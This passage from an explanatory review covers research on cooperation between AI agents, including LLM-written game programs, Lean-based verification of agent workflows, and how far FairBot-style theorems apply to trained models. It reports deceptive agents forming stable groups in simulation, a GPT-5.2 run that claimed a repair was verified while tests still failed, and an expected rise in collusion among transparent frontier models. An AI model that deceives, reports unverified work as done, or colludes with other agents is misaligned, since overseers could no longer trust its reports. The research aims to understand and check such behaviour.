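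Tit for tat is common in training text, so the agents may have recalled it rather than worked it out. Over ten rounds, a program can also respond to earlier moves, so these results don't show that models would find anything like FairBot for a single round. In a simulated population, both the honest and the deceptive agents could form stable groups. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the pure payoff maximisers displaced both. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not try to verify any of the programs formally, and they leave open whether code written by language models can be given machine-checkable safety proofs.

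### Checking the workflow around the model

Another approach is to verify the instructions that a model follows. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) represents an agent's workflow as a graph of steps and uses Lean to check it. Lean checks the workflow's structure, for example whether a step reads a variable that no earlier step has produced. It also checks the workflow's meaning. Each step has conditions that must hold before it runs and conditions that it should establish, and Lean checks that earlier steps supply everything that later ones need.

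In one workflow for repairing software, the final step had to verify a repair using evidence from an earlier step. But every step was set to run without access to the conversation so far, so the final step would not have had that evidence. A check found this mistake before anyone ran the workflow.

The proof assumes that if the conditions before a step hold, the model can carry out the step and make the conditions after it true. A theorem about the model's own behaviour would have to prove this assumption, called LLMExec. Wang and colleagues justify it on the grounds that language models are usually reliable on short tasks. They also use a language model to write the conditions from the instructions, so a workflow can pass even if its conditions don't capture what its designer meant.

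A third check tests the assumption on individual runs. It uses Lean and ordinary code, and another language model judges conditions stated only in words. In one run, GPT-5.2 treated a repair as verified although some tests still failed. The check traced the failure to that step, and a revised instruction led to a correct repair.

The method seems useful in practice. On 50 hard programming tasks, five models solved 58% on average with workflows that passed the second check and 43% with workflows that failed it. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. Each group contained only three workflows, so part of the difference may come from which workflows were chosen. Lean certifies only that the instructions fit together, so a model may still not follow them.

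### What carries over

The case for idealised theory is strongest where a theorem doesn't depend on how the agents work inside. The result about undetectable deviations, for example, holds for any finite set of programs that always return a move, including neural networks. To apply it, a designer needs to know only what each side can observe, which the designer often controls. Similarly, the analysis of learners in Newcomb-like problems correctly indicates which way training would push Kimi without any description of Kimi's reasoning.

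Levine mentions work by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showing that people who send AI agents to play a game for them can sometimes change the agents' options and incentives so that none of the people does worse, without having to predict how the agents will play. Levine also values the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept for cooperation between AI agents that are transparent to each other.

The case against applying theorems to trained systems holds for theorems about particular programs. DupocBot is safe because it cooperates only after finding a sound proof. A language model that cooperates because someone told it that it had scored 95% on an unrelated similarity test has no such protection, even if the two behave alike in an experiment. Theorems about agents that keep their decision rule are also hard to apply to trained systems, because 70 steps of training were enough to change which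 rule Kimi endorsed.

Duclaux and colleagues accept that much work remains before their theory applies to large neural networks. They expect that methods for analysing a network's internal computation will help by identifying features that other agents could use to predict its behaviour. They also expect greater transparency to lead to more collusion among frontier language models, but their experiments used only the eight short programs.
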